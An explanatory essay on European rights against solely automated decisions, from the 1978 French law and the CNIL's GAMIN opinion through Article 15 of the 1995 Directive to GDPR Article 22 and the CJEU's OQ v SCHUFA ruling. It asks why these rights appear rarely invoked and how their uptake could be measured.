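# Why individual rights against automated decisions were rarely invoked, and what that implies for AI

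## What are these rights, and what would count as using them?

European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions that a computer makes about them on its own. French law has contained a version of this right since 1978. The European Union adopted its own in Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, and the current version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. There is little public evidence of people using any of these provisions. This may mean that hardly anyone uses the right, but there could be just as little evidence if the right were working inside companies, out of public view. The explanation therefore needs testing before anyone draws a lesson from it about AI.

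### A refused loan

Suppose someone applies for a loan on a bank's website and software rejects the application. The bank is the controller, meaning it decides why and how to use personal data and is therefore responsible for the decision. The applicant is the data subject. If the software used income, address or past debts to estimate how likely the applicant was to repay, it carried out profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict a person's traits. An applicant who thinks the bank broke the rules can complain to a data protection authority, the public regulator that enforces the law.

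Real cases are messier, often because more than one company is involved. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), concerns a woman identified only as OQ. A lender refused her a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German company that scores consumers' creditworthiness for its clients. To score a person, SCHUFA assigns her to a group with similar characteristics and predicts that she will behave as the group has. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the erasure of entries she considered wrong. The company told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only passed on information, and that its clients made the actual decisions.

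### What Article 22 covers

Whether Article 22 applied to OQ depended on who had made the decision, and how. Article 22(1) of the European Union's regulation gives a person "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The CJEU splits this into three conditions that must all hold: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and its effects are serious enough.

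The GDPR does not define "decision", and SCHUFA in effect argued that a score is only preparation for one. The judges disagreed because the German court that referred the case had found that a bank refuses a consumer's loan in almost every case where the score is too low. On those facts, the score itself was the decision. The judges also saw that SCHUFA's reading would leave OQ without an explanation, since SCHUFA would not owe her one if it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give her one because it generally would not know how the score was produced. According to the CJEU's press summary, the article covers scoring only in so far as clients give the score "a determining role" in granting credit.

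The fullest guidance on the word "solely" is in the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) from the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint advisory body of Europe's data protection authorities. It compares two online loan applications. If an employee decides on the basis of a computer-generated profile, the decision is not solely automated. If an algorithm decides and the applicant receives the answer without any meaningful human assessment beforehand, it is. Token human involvement, such as an employee routinely applying whatever the system produces, does not change this. The person involved needs the authority and competence to alter the result and should consider all the relevant data. A decision can also be automated without profiling. A speeding fine based purely on camera evidence is an example, though it would involve profiling if the amount depended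 on how the driver had behaved over time.

Legal effects include the cancellation of a contract, the denial of housing benefit or a refusal of entry to a country. The Article 29 Working Party listed decisions on credit, access to health services, jobs and university admissions among those with similarly significant effects. Most targeted advertising does not affect people enough to count, but the regulators allowed for exceptions, such as a person in financial difficulty who keeps seeing advertisements for high-interest loans.

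A decision that meets all these conditions can still be lawful, since Article 22 has three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. The regulators read "necessary" strictly: if a less intrusive method would work as well, the exception fails. They did accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applicants for one post might need a machine to make the first cut.
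- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. The GDPR's preamble mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Tighter limits apply where the decision uses sensitive data, for instance on health or religion.

Where a controller relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. For decisions that a statute authorises, Article 22 requires only "suitable measures", but in OQ's case the CJEU held that these must include the same rights. The preamble also lists a right to an explanation of the decision, which is missing from the article itself. Lee Bygrave, a law scholar at the University of Oslo, thinks the omission matters less than it seems. In *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*, he argues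 that the right to contest a decision is really a right of review, and that a fair review must include reasons. He regards the right to demand proper human review as the most valuable part of the article.

Someone can therefore "use Article 22" in two ways. A refused applicant may argue that the bank was not allowed to automate the decision at all, or may accept that an exception applies and ask for a person to review the decision. The second use may well be more common, but outsiders are less likely to hear about it.

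Before Article 22 took effect, Mendoza and Bygrave (2017), in *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, found it stronger on its face than its 1995 predecessor but questioned whether it would have much practical impact on automated profiling. The Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed amendments to EU digital law, included a change to Article 22, but a draft compromise among the member states left that change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

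### Who has to move first

People are unlikely to object to an automated decision if they do not know that a computer made it. The GDPR addresses this by requiring controllers to inform them. Under Article 13, a controller that collects data from a person must disclose at that moment, without being asked, whether it makes automated decisions covered by Article 22. It must also give meaningful information about the logic involved and about the significance and likely consequences for the person. Article 14 extends this duty to data obtained elsewhere, normally with a deadline of one month. Article 15, the right of access, covers the same information, but the controller has to provide it only if the person asks.

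Articles 13 and 14 create standing duties, which bind an organisation whether or not anyone complains. Article 15 is an individually triggered right, so SCHUFA owed OQ nothing under it until she wrote to them. The right to human intervention works the same way. A controller must make a review available, but the review takes place only if somebody requests it.

The authorities and the CJEU treat the core of Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects, while Bygrave prefers to read it as a right that people exercise at their own discretion. If it is a prohibition, a bank that puts a real loan officer in charge of refusals has complied without any customer having to invoke anything. A low number of objections would then be consistent with either good compliance or no compliance.

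### How a case starts

The simplest way to use these rights is to send a request to the controller. This is free unless the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The controller has one month to respond and can extend that by two months if the request is complex. If it refuses, it must explain why and tell the person that they can complain to the regulator or go to court.

A person can also complain to a data protection authority, for example in the country where they live or work. This is also free. The authority must investigate "to the extent appropriate", which gives it a good deal of discretion. If it fails to report on progress or the outcome within three months, the complainant can take it to court.

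A person can sue the controller, including for compensation, or sue the authority over how it handled a complaint. A non-profit organisation can bring either lawsuit on a person's behalf, and member states may allow such organisations to act even when no affected person has asked them to.

Finally, an authority can open an investigation on its own initiative, even if no data subject has noticed anything. It can demand information, carry out audits, enter premises and ban the processing. For violations of people's rights under the GDPR, including Article 22, it can impose fines of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more.

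OQ went through most of this. After SCHUFA answered her, she complained to the authority for the state of Hesse on 18 October 2018. It rejected her complaint on 3 June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred questions to the CJEU in October 2021. The CJEU answered on 7 December 2023, more than five years after her complaint. SCHUFA told the judges that it had already erased the score. According to *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), a post on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, the case was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

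Her case also shows how hard it is to count uses of these rights. She asked SCHUFA and the regulator for access and erasure. The Wiesbaden judges raised the Article 22 question because they needed the answer to decide her appeal. A count of Article 22 judgments would therefore put OQ at the top of the list, even though a count of requests for human review would leave her out.

### What an outsider can see

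Outsiders can see almost none of the requests made to companies, because these are kept in customer service files and the GDPR does not require controllers to publish how many they receive. Many requests will not mention the law. A customer who calls the bank and asks someone to take another look is seeking human intervention, but the bank may well log the call as an ordinary complaint.

Complaints are a little easier to see. Every data protection authority must publish an annual report, but the report "may include a list of types of infringement", so an authority that gives no figures for Article 22 breaks no rule. Rulings and formal decisions are the most visible part, and researchers have mostly had to work from them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, a 2022 think tank survey, drew on 19 court rulings and more than 50 decisions, opinions and guidance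 documents from regulators, covering 18 countries of the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and the EU's own data protection supervisor. It used publicly available material, some of it older than the GDPR, and included cases in which the system turned out not to meet the conditions of Article 22. "Rarely invoked" is a fair description of a record like that, but the record is very little evidence of how often customers try to use these rights by phoning a company.

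Surveys can reveal some use of these rights that published records miss. In 2024 the national authorities, working together through the European Data Protection Board, examined how controllers handle the right of access. Sidley's *EDPB Adopts Report on GDPR Right of Access* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives the number of controllers involved as 1,185. The EDPB (2025) reported that the authorities were surprised by how many of the controllers that responded had received very few access requests. This rare evidence from inside organisations suggests that unpublished files do not fully explain why use appears low. However, it concerns only the right of access, and many of those controllers may make no important automated decisions.

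Surveying the public gives a different picture. In a 2019 survey by Eurobarometer, the EU's polling programme, 18% said they had exercised their right of access. Both findings can be true if requests go mainly to a small number of large organisations. The survey also found that 41% had heard of a right to have a say in automated decisions. The three rights people had used most were objecting to direct marketing (24%), access (18%) and correction (16%), so at most 16% had used the right on automated decisions. That upper limit is too high to show whether use was rare, and respondents may not have had Article 22 in mind when they answered.

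### What a proper measure would need

To measure uptake, we would have to divide the number of cases by the number of decisions that the right covers. The GDPR does not require controllers to report the number of decisions.

The rate of use depends on which group the requests are measured against. Suppose a lender makes a million solely automated loan decisions in a year, refuses 50,000 applicants and receives 500 requests for human review. The rate is 0.05% of all decisions, but 1% of refusals, which excludes people who got their loan and had nothing to contest. If 5,000 of the refusals were mistakes, and all 500 requests came from people wrongly refused, then 10% of those with a good case used the right. This last figure is the most useful for judging whether the right protects people, but it is also the hardest to get, because it requires an independent check of which refusals were wrong.

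The numerator also needs to be defined carefully. OQ's request, complaint and appeal were one dispute and should count once. Investigations that regulators open on their own initiative should be counted separately, because they may protect thousands of people who never invoked a right. Each request should also be recorded with its result, because people gain little from using a right to review if the review always confirms the computer's answer.

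Even with perfect records, the number of covered decisions, against which uptake is measured, would change. Before the December 2023 ruling, a credit agency could argue that its scores were not decisions and that it therefore made no covered decisions. After the ruling, every score on which a lender draws strongly counts, although the scoring itself had not changed. Controllers can also change the number. A bank that adds a human reviewer with real authority removes its refusals from the count. A study of uptake would have to record when this happens and check whether the reviewers ever change a result.

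## What happened under the French law of 1978?

France's rule on automated decisions grew out of a scandal over the linking of government files. In 1974 the press revealed SAFARI, a project to use the social security number as the single identifier in all public registers and files. Officials could then have combined the records that separate departments held on the same person. Vitalis describes in *Informatique et liberté* how the newspaper *Le Monde* connected the project's name with a hunt for the French in March 1974. The government barred its departments from linking any more files without the Prime Minister's permission and asked a commission to propose legislation.

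The commission's report, the *Rapport Tricot* (1975), found few actual infringements up to then. It still recommended an independent body to oversee the use of computers. Parliament created one in the law of 6 January 1978, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), which is still France's data protection authority. The CNIL's *Premier rapport au Président de la République et au Parlement* (1980) quotes the commission's hope that such a body would be the "organ of social conscience" on computing. Vitalis, writing before the government presented its bill, thought that protection centred on the individual would be fragile.

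Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, discusses Senator Jacques Thyraud's 1977 report on the bill. Thyraud pointed to "crime coefficients" in the United States, apparently scores of how likely a person was to offend. He warned that decisions could lose their human character and that people would take "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", especially where somebody had to interpret the law. He also admitted that human decision-makers make mistakes. Djeffal notes that the senators seem to have had a distant scenario in mind more than any particular system. If so, a small number of complaints in the early years could just mean that French organisations were not yet making many decisions this way.

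The government's draft of August 1976 covered only courts and public administration, and Parliament extended it to private decisions. The *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique et aux libertés* (1977), which the Sénat, the upper house, passed on 17 November, already contained a stricter rule for courts than for everyone else.

### Articles 2 and 3

Article 2 of the 1978 law dealt with decisions that involve an assessment of human behaviour. A court could not base such a decision on automated processing that produced a profile of the person or their personality, and an administration or a company could not make the profile its only basis. A judge therefore had to disregard a computer-generated personality profile, while a bank manager could use one if something else also supported the decision.

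Article 2 went further than Article 22 of the GDPR in that it had no exceptions for contracts or consent and did not require the decision to have serious effects. But it applied only where someone was judging behaviour and the computer had produced a profile, so it probably would not have covered a fine calculated from one speed camera reading. Article 2 was also plainly a prohibition, so the fact that few people cited it does not by itself show that it failed.

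Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and to contest "the information and the reasoning" used in automated processing when an organisation relied on the results against them. Individuals had to invoke this right themselves. It applied even if the decision was only partly automated. If a loan officer considered a computer's score and then refused the loan, the applicant could still ask how the computer had arrived at the score, but had to know that the score existed.

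Criminal law did little to enforce either article. The main offences listed in the CNIL's *2eme rapport d'activité* (1982) are failing to register a processing operation, recording forbidden kinds of data, disclosing data and using data for a different purpose. It was not an offence for an organisation to refuse to show a person their own file, and the CNIL was pressing the Ministry of Justice for a decree to make it one.

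### What people complained about

The CNIL received 136 complaints between 30 September 1980 and 15 October 1981. Of these, 55 came from people whom the military service offices had refused access to their files. The CNIL reported in its second annual report that the others were mainly about illegal record-keeping or the use of computers to build profiles. Profiling therefore already bothered some people, but the CNIL mentions neither Article 2 nor Article 3 in any of the individual complaints it describes.

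The CNIL settled them on other grounds. For example, a house painter was banned from writing cheques after the postal and telecommunications service wrongly took money from the painter's account. The service quickly admitted its mistake, but the rules allowed only the painter's bank to cancel the ban, and only if the bank itself had made the mistake. The bank had not, so it refused. The CNIL turned to the law's articles on correcting inaccurate data, and in February 1981 the Banque de France, which kept the register, agreed to erase the entry. For someone in this position, correcting the record was much more practical than disputing the reasoning of a computer system.

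Another complaint was explicitly about a profile. A dentists' confederation had sent its members a detailed questionnaire about the laboratories that made their patients' dentures, covering prices, delivery times, quality of work and union membership. An association of laboratory owners objected. The CNIL found that the questionnaire aimed to define a profile of the technicians, but it based its decision on the rules about collecting data fairly and recording union membership. It required that the answers on membership be destroyed. Article 2 would have helped little, because the dentists had drawn only statistics from the answers and nobody had yet used them to make a decision.

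The case closest to the concerns behind Article 2 involved the carmaker Peugeot, whose personnel file included subjective criteria about its staff. After a complaint, a CNIL agent investigated, and the CNIL had Peugeot delete the relevant heading. The CNIL gave insufficient safeguards as its reason and cited no article. A search of the annual reports for "Article 2" would therefore miss this case, although one complaint changed how a large employer recorded information about its workers.

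Article 3 is even harder to find. In its chapter on the right of access, the CNIL notes that this article lets people learn how a system they wish to contest works, but says the subject is outside the chapter's scope. In October 1981 it published a brochure explaining to the public how to see and correct their files. If the regulator was not promoting the right to challenge a computer's reasoning, it is unsurprising that the public made little use of it.

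Complaints were still few at the end of the decade. The CNIL's *9e rapport d'activité* (1989) gives 365 for 1987 and 478 for 1988, on all subjects. In 1988 organisations filed 21,988 notifications of data processing and requests for the CNIL's opinion, or 46 for every complaint, though one filing could cover millions of people or only a small firm's payroll. These brought the total filed over about a decade to 193,022. Letters about insurance, banks and credit, including requests for advice and for access, rose from 82 in 1987 to 114 in 1988, so the CNIL cannot have received more than about a hundred complaints about credit scoring that year.

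People also made little use of simpler rights. When the mail-order trade association surveyed its members around 1981, they reported that access requests were very rare. Telephone subscribers could, free of charge, have their names left off the lists that the telephone service passed on to others, but the CNIL's *8e rapport d'activité* (1988) says this right was very little used and asks for the public to be told about it. In 1988, requests to come off mail-order and press mailing lists almost doubled, from 424 to 832, which the CNIL attributed largely to newspaper articles. One year's figures cannot prove much, but they fit the idea that people will use a right once they have heard of it and can exercise it with a short letter, neither of which was true of Articles 2 and 3.

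### GAMIN

The fullest early application of these articles concerned GAMIN (*gestion automatisée de médecine infantile*), a computer system for processing children's health certificates. A 1970 law had introduced the certificates, which doctors filled in for every child on the eighth day and in the ninth and twenty-fourth months. From 1973, the health ministry offered the system to local mother-and-child health services. By the time the CNIL examined it, 34 of France's departments, its main local administrative areas, were using it. Together they accounted for 60% of young children.

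GAMIN combined about 170 medical and social risk factors. When a child's certificates matched the criteria, the computer printed a sheet marking the child as a priority, and the local health team could decide to follow the family more closely. The ministry wanted to direct help to the families who needed it most and to make sure children with a detected illness or disability received treatment. It also wanted anonymous statistics and material for medical research.

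The ministry asked for the CNIL's opinion on 20 August 1980. According to the CNIL, few computer systems had caused such strong and persistent anxiety. It met with the ministry many times and heard from trade unions and the professional bodies for doctors and midwives. Its account mentions no complaint from a parent. On 16 June 1981 it gave an unfavourable opinion on the system's main purposes.

The CNIL found no breach of Article 2. It accepted that the printed sheet could count as a profile, but considered it only one element in the doctor's decision. The CJEU faced the same question four decades later in OQ's case, when it asked how heavily banks relied on her score. The CNIL gives no figure for how often doctors disagreed with GAMIN, but it mentions that processing was sometimes so slow that teams had to decide before the sheet arrived, which is some evidence that they could manage without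 it. Like GAMIN, the French family benefits algorithm challenged in a later case picks out people for closer attention.

The objections rested on Articles 1 and 3. Article 1 requires computing to serve every citizen and not to harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberty. On this basis, the CNIL objected to the automated preselection of children for medical and social surveillance. Many practitioners considered the model uncertain, and departments applied it with local variations because there was no general agreement on the national table of criteria.

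The CNIL also found the inputs badly mixed. Some criteria recorded facts, others depended on the judgement of the doctor filling in the certificate, and the computer generated more by combining the first two kinds. Social and occupational details appeared next to medical ones. The CNIL added its reservations under Article 3 at this point. It did not explain the connection, but presumably a parent would have struggled to contest reasoning based on so many kinds of criteria. Doctors also completed the certificates unevenly, which added to the problem. Later in the same report, the CNIL concluded that for its main purpose the system was either questionable, or useless or unused.

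The CNIL allowed GAMIN to continue for anonymous statistics and gave the ministry until June 1982 to report what it had changed. The CNIL's *4e rapport d'activité* (1984) contains another opinion on the automated processing of birth health certificates.

In the GAMIN case, Article 3 protected people who had not invoked it. The CNIL used an individual right as a standard for judging the whole system, and a single opinion covered children in 34 departments whose parents may never have heard of the sheet. But by then the software had been sorting infants for about eight years, including more than three after Parliament passed the law.

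### How much did prior review do?

The French law may have worked mainly through advance review of systems by the regulator, the CNIL, leaving individuals little need to act. The legal structure supports this reading, at least for public bodies. They had to obtain the CNIL's opinion before introducing automated processing of personal data. The government could override an unfavourable opinion only by a decree issued with the agreement of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and as of late 1981 the government had never done so. The CNIL's *6e rapport d'activité* (1986) describes the institution as keener to prevent than to punish.

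The CNIL rarely refused a proposal. By the end of 1988 it had adopted 751 favourable opinions and 19 unfavourable ones, so about 2.5% of its express opinions were refusals. This understates its influence, because it usually got what it wanted by amending a project. When the interior ministry computerised foreigners' residence permits, for instance, the CNIL demanded security measures to stop anyone from using software to sort people by racial origin or by political or religious opinion. The CNIL explained that the published regulations did not show such changes, only that the ministry had consulted it.

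However, 163,827 of the 193,022 filings (85%) were simplified declarations, in which an organisation mostly just confirmed that it was following a standard the CNIL had already written. The CNIL also reported that in 1988 it adopted 113 express opinions and gave 1,145 tacit ones, so about nine in ten opinions that year were tacit. An opinion was tacit when the CNIL did not answer by the deadline, in which case the law presumed approval. Some of those projects may have been too routine to need discussion, but a tacit opinion is poor evidence that anyone had closely examined how a system reached its results.

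Reviews sometimes followed complaints. Families in the Val-d'Oise, near Paris, had complained about AUDASS, a computer file on children in the care of social services, and the health ministry then asked the CNIL for an opinion. The CNIL had the ministry remove records of children's imprisonment, the times they had run away and their families' countries of origin. It also required records to be erased fifteen months after a child left the service, and recommended that departments with their own systems bring them into line. A handful of families thus obtained changes for many others. They needed a regulator that could examine the entire file, though it might have taken longer to act if they had not complained.

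The CNIL did not think its review was enough, and wrote in its second report that control over the computerised use of personal data would become truly effective only when the people on file exercised it themselves. It may have said so because it was a young institution with a small staff. Still, the record up to 1988 supports a limited version of the prior-review reading. For large public systems, review achieved things that no individual claim under Articles 2 or 3 is known to have achieved. This does not extend to private companies, which generally had only to declare their processing and did not need the CNIL's opinion.

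### Credit scoring

Credit scoring was the obvious private-sector case for applying Articles 2 and 3, because lenders used profiles to judge how a person was likely to behave, and applicants at least knew when they had been refused. The CNIL dealt with lending through general rules, first in 1980 and then in a recommendation of July 1988. Yet its president, Jacques Fauvet, wrote in his preface to the CNIL's report for 1988 that Articles 2 and 3 already provided an answer to the new questions raised by expert systems, programs designed to imitate the judgement of specialists.

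Lenders brought the main court case. In 1998 the CNIL revised its recommendation to stop them from using nationality as a factor in credit scores, and their trade association challenged the change. On 30 October 2001 the Conseil d'État ruled for the association. It held that nationality could be one factor in a statistical calculation of risk, provided that lenders did not reject applications without examining them individually. The human examination that Article 2 was supposed to guarantee thus helped to justify including nationality in the score. Applicants did not sue, and they had less to gain. A refused customer could have expected, at best, another look at one loan, whereas the association was defending a method that its members used on every application.

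Parliament rewrote the 1978 law in 2004, partly to bring it into line with the European directive. *Loi no 2004-801 du 6 août 2004* (2004), published in the *Journal officiel de la République française*, kept the strict rule for courts but loosened the one for companies. A decision about entering into or performing a contract no longer counted as solely automated if the person had been able to present their observations. A lender could now let software refuse an application as long as the applicant had a chance to respond. The old law had banned companies from relying on the profile alone, but for contracts the protection now depended largely on the customer speaking up.

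The same reform strengthened prior review. Companies now needed the CNIL's authorisation, rather than just a declaration, for processing that could exclude people from a contract where no law or regulation provided for it. This included credit scoring. To avoid examining every lender's application separately, the CNIL issued a blanket authorisation in February 2006. Lenders that undertook to follow its conditions could go ahead, and only those that wanted to depart from them had to apply individually. The CNIL finally had the power to approve private scoring systems in advance, and it used that power mostly to set common terms. It returned to the subject in its 2026 recommendation on credit.

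## What happened when the right became European law in 1995?

Before 1995, fewer than a handful of countries had followed France in restricting automated decisions, among them Portugal in 1991 and Spain in 1992 (Bygrave 2000, *Minding the machine*). Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive then obliged every EU member state to grant people a right against such decisions. No case about Article 15 reached the CJEU before the GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018.

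### Five years of negotiation

The first draft appeared in a 1990 package of proposals from the European Commission, the *Commission Communication on the protection of individuals*. It gave people the right not to be subject to any public or private decision assessing their conduct whose "sole basis" was automatic processing of data defining their profile or personality. The draft had no exceptions. Djeffal sees an obvious link to the French law, which also concerned profiles and the assessment of human behaviour.

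The Commission wanted people to take part in decisions that mattered to them. It feared that powerful institutions would base decisions on a person's "data shadow", the profile they held of that person, and leave the person no way to influence the result. Even a perfectly accurate profile would not have solved this problem, because the person could still have no say in the decision.

A separate, stricter proposal in the same package would have banned telephone companies from using subscriber data to build profiles of their customers. Later drafts dropped the ban on the grounds of subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should leave to member states what they can handle themselves. Article 15 restricted only how organisations used profiles, and Bygrave found no other provision in the directive that specifically addressed creating them.

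In March 1992 the European Parliament proposed exceptions for people who had asked for or consented to the assessment, and for certain contracts. In return, it wanted people to have a right to learn and challenge "the information and arguments" behind an automated result that harmed them. This right resembled Article 3 of the French law.

In its amended proposal of October 1992, the Commission accepted an exception for contracts but rejected one for consent. It reasoned that a job-seeker is not on equal terms with an employer, so neither consent nor the hope of a contract protects them enough. Under the new draft, an organisation could automate a decision about a contract if the person got what they had asked for, or if it took suitable measures to protect the person's interests, which had to include a chance to defend their point of view. A statute could also authorise automated decisions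 if it laid down safeguards.

The Commission's commentary explained how this would work for loans. A bank could let software approve applications on its own, but if the score was negative, the bank had to protect the applicant, for example by delaying its final answer until someone had carried out a "flesh and blood" study of the case. Applicants with negative scores would then have had a human review without asking for one, but the article itself did not require this.

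In its 1992 commentary, the Commission also worried that human decision-makers might give too much weight to a computer's output, which had "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and so abdicate their own responsibility. This concern was about people deferring to machines, but the article covered only decisions based solely on automatic processing. The Commission partly closed the gap by saying that the rule prohibited the "strict application" of a system's results. An employer could not, for instance, reject an applicant purely because of a computerised psychological test. But the rule probably would not have covered a manager who considered the test along with an interview and trusted the test far too much.

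Member states' governments negotiated the text in the Council. CIPIL, a law research centre at the University of Cambridge, lists more than thirty meetings of the Council's data protection working party between 1991 and 1994 in its index of the drafting documents. According to Djeffal, the Council reportedly disagreed about whether to include a rule on automated decisions.

The final Article 15 covered decisions that had legal effects on a person or significantly affected them. The decision had to rest solely on automated processing intended to evaluate "certain personal aspects", such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. This was broader than the 1992 version, which had required a personality profile and an adverse effect. But the safeguard for contracts became weaker. Under the 1992 draft, suitable measures "must include" a chance for people to defend their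 point of view, while the final text gave this only as an example.

The right Parliament had proposed to challenge the computer's reasoning also disappeared. People kept a right to know the logic involved, but they had to request it under the right of access in Article 12. Under the preamble, this right must not harm trade secrets, although an organisation could not cite them to withhold all information.

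### A house of cards

Four conditions had to hold before anyone could use Article 15, as Bygrave read it:

- There was a decision.
- It had legal or otherwise significant effects on the person.
- It was based solely on automated processing.
- The processing was intended to evaluate personal aspects.

The right applied only if every condition was met, so Bygrave compared it to a "house of cards" that common data practices could easily topple. The text also left much of the meaning of those conditions unclear, and there was little authoritative guidance.

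The fourth condition, which Article 22 of the GDPR no longer states, could exclude ordinary decisions. A bank's computer that refused to pay out cash was not evaluating the customer's character if the account was simply empty, but it was if the refusal rested on an analysis of their payment history. Bygrave was less certain about a computer that used only people's income and assets to decide whether they qualified for a pension. He saw solid grounds for including this decision, but a 1997 Norwegian government report had taken the opposite view.

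The word "solely" also caused trouble. Taken literally, it might exclude every decision, because people write the software. Bygrave therefore argued that a decision should count as solely automated if nobody actively assessed the computer's result before it became final, even if an employee signed the letter. European regulators took much the same position in 2017, but until then organisations had little official guidance that a signature was not enough.

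Even a decision that met all four conditions could fall under an exception. The exception for contracts applied when a person's request had been granted, on the assumption that they then had nothing to complain about. Bygrave gave the example of a bank whose online service offers a customer a loan without taking into account details of the customer's life that would have justified a larger loan on better terms. The exception applies because the bank has granted the request, and the customer may be quite satisfied. Similarly, an employer could hire someone based only on a psychometric test, even if the test had failed to show that the person was qualified for a better job.

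People whose requests had failed were in an only slightly stronger position. Bygrave thought a successful objection under Article 15 required the controller only to review critically the criteria or factors behind the decision. The controller would not have to change them or consider any others, though the review might well lead it to do so. Applying to another bank could easily have been a better use of a refused borrower's time.

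Bygrave still considered the article important as a statement of principle. Because people could also ask for the logic behind a decision, organisations had to understand their systems and keep documentation ready, including which categories of data the systems used and what role those categories played. A company that took this seriously might have improved its system before any customer complained.

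Regulators treated the rule on automated decisions as secondary. When the Article 29 Working Party set out what it expected of data protection laws outside Europe, it classed the rule as an additional principle for certain types of processing, not a basic one. It did want the rule in Safe Harbor, the 2000 arrangement for transferring personal data to the United States, but the final terms did not include it.

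### Different rules in different countries

The directive required member states to grant a right, but let them choose how. Belgium's law of 1998 prohibited such decisions outright. Norway, which is outside the EU but adopted the same rules, gave people a right they could choose to exercise. Italy did both in its code of 2003. According to Mendoza and Bygrave, it prohibited courts and public administrations from judging a person's conduct solely on the basis of an automated profile, but gave people only a qualified right to object to similar decisions by private organisations. Ireland was the only country in Europe to allow an exception for consent. The Commission had rejected that exception in 1992, and the GDPR later introduced it everywhere.

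A lack of objections is therefore more worrying in Norway, where the protection depended on them, than in Belgium. In Belgium, a bank that refused loans by computer broke the law from the first refusal, unless a legal exception applied.

European legislators could have settled the matter by writing a prohibition themselves, as they did for police and judicial cooperation in 2008. That year's framework decision allowed automated decisions only where a law authorised them and protected the person's interests. Mendoza and Bygrave note that this works as a prohibition, although it is phrased as a permission. Suspects therefore did not have to object first, whereas people dealing with a bank or an employer had that protection only if their own country had chosen a prohibition.

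### What reached the courts

Article 15 never came before the CJEU, according to the European Law Blog's *The ECJ’s First Landmark Case on Automated Decision-Making* (2023). By the time the CJEU ruled in OQ's case, the GDPR had replaced the directive.

Individuals were able to bring data protection questions to the CJEU, so a lack of access does not explain this. In 2015, the court invalidated the Commission decision behind Safe Harbor, an arrangement for data transfers to the United States. The case began with one person, Maximillian Schrems, who used the directive to challenge the Irish data protection authority. However, Schrems was attacking a general decision, so he had much more to win than someone disputing a single loan.

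The CJEU also answers questions about the meaning of EU law only when a national court asks. The lack of a ruling means that no national court asked it this question, but people may still have objected. For example, a national judge may have decided a case on other grounds.

Germany came close to producing a reference on 28 January 2014, when the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, ruled on the scoring system of SCHUFA, the company that OQ later challenged. Mendoza and Bygrave explain that the court found the German version of Article 15 did not cover the system. In its view, the automated part only prepared the evidence, and a person then decided whether to give credit. Scoring would count as an automated decision only if the organisation responsible relied on the score alone, without examining the substance further.

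Here the claim failed because one condition was not met. A person was involved between the score and the loan decision, so the court did not need to consider how serious the effects were or whether an exception applied. Its test was reasonable in principle and close to Bygrave's, but it was hard to know how much that person really did. If the court had asked the CJEU what "solely" required, Europe might have had an answer nine years earlier.

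Court cases are a particularly poor guide to decisions by public authorities. Many countries already gave people broad rights to appeal these decisions under ordinary administrative law, which is why Bygrave expected Article 15 to matter more in the private sector. Someone who had lost a housing benefit could argue in a normal appeal that the decision was wrong, and perhaps get the money back, without having to prove that a computer had made the decision alone. Low use of Article 15 against public authorities therefore need not mean that people were unprotected.

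### Were there many decisions to object to?

Perhaps people rarely invoked the right because there were few fully automated decisions. This explanation is quite persuasive for the early years. In 1992 the Commission wrote that the misuse of computers in decision-making "may become a major problem in future", which Djeffal takes as an admission that it was not one yet. The admission carries some weight because the Commission was arguing for a new rule and had good reason to make the problem sound urgent. In 2000 Bygrave still thought that the decisions described in Article 15 seemed "far from widespread".

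Neither of them had counted, however, and Bygrave mentions that computers were already often used to assess credit, insurance premiums and welfare entitlements. He also cites a 1990 description of Norway's housing aid system, which was largely but not completely automated. In 2017 Mendoza and Bygrave cited research on software that ranked job applicants and could be used to reject some of them automatically. If a shortage of automated decisions had been the main obstacle, we would expect more disputes to reach the courts as the technology spread. But the only judgment Mendoza and Bygrave cite on the scope of Article 15 is the German one of 2014, which in their view touched on the subject only briefly.

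The size of the shortage also depends on what counts as fully automated. If lenders in 2014 already followed SCHUFA's scores as closely as they did in OQ's case, their employees may have been approving the computer's answer more than deciding for themselves, and Article 15 could have covered many refusals that nobody recognised as automated. If the employees often disagreed with the score, the Federal Court of Justice was right and people had far fewer automated decisions to object to.

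## How often has Article 22 been used since 2018, and who started the cases?

The Future of Privacy Forum's survey of May 2022 is the fullest count of cases on automated decisions. It covers more than 70 court rulings and regulators' documents, which is a small number for most of Europe, and fewer still depended on Article 22. Some of the documents are general guidance, not responses to someone invoking a right, and in many of the cases the regulator or judge relied on other parts of the law.

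*ADM and the GDPR Case-Law in Specific Scenarios*, the survey's chapter on workplaces, facial recognition and credit, includes both cases that applied Article 22 and cases that did not. In July 2021 Spain's data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona €2.5 million for using facial recognition in 48 shops to look for two people whom a court had banned. Its reasons included the use of biometric data, poor information for shoppers and the lack of a risk assessment. Regulators in Finland, Bulgaria and the German state of Saxony did apply Article 22 to the systems they examined.

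No newer count of the same kind seems to exist. The law firm Covington (2025) noted a growing number of national court decisions on automated decision-making, so the 2022 figures are now too low.

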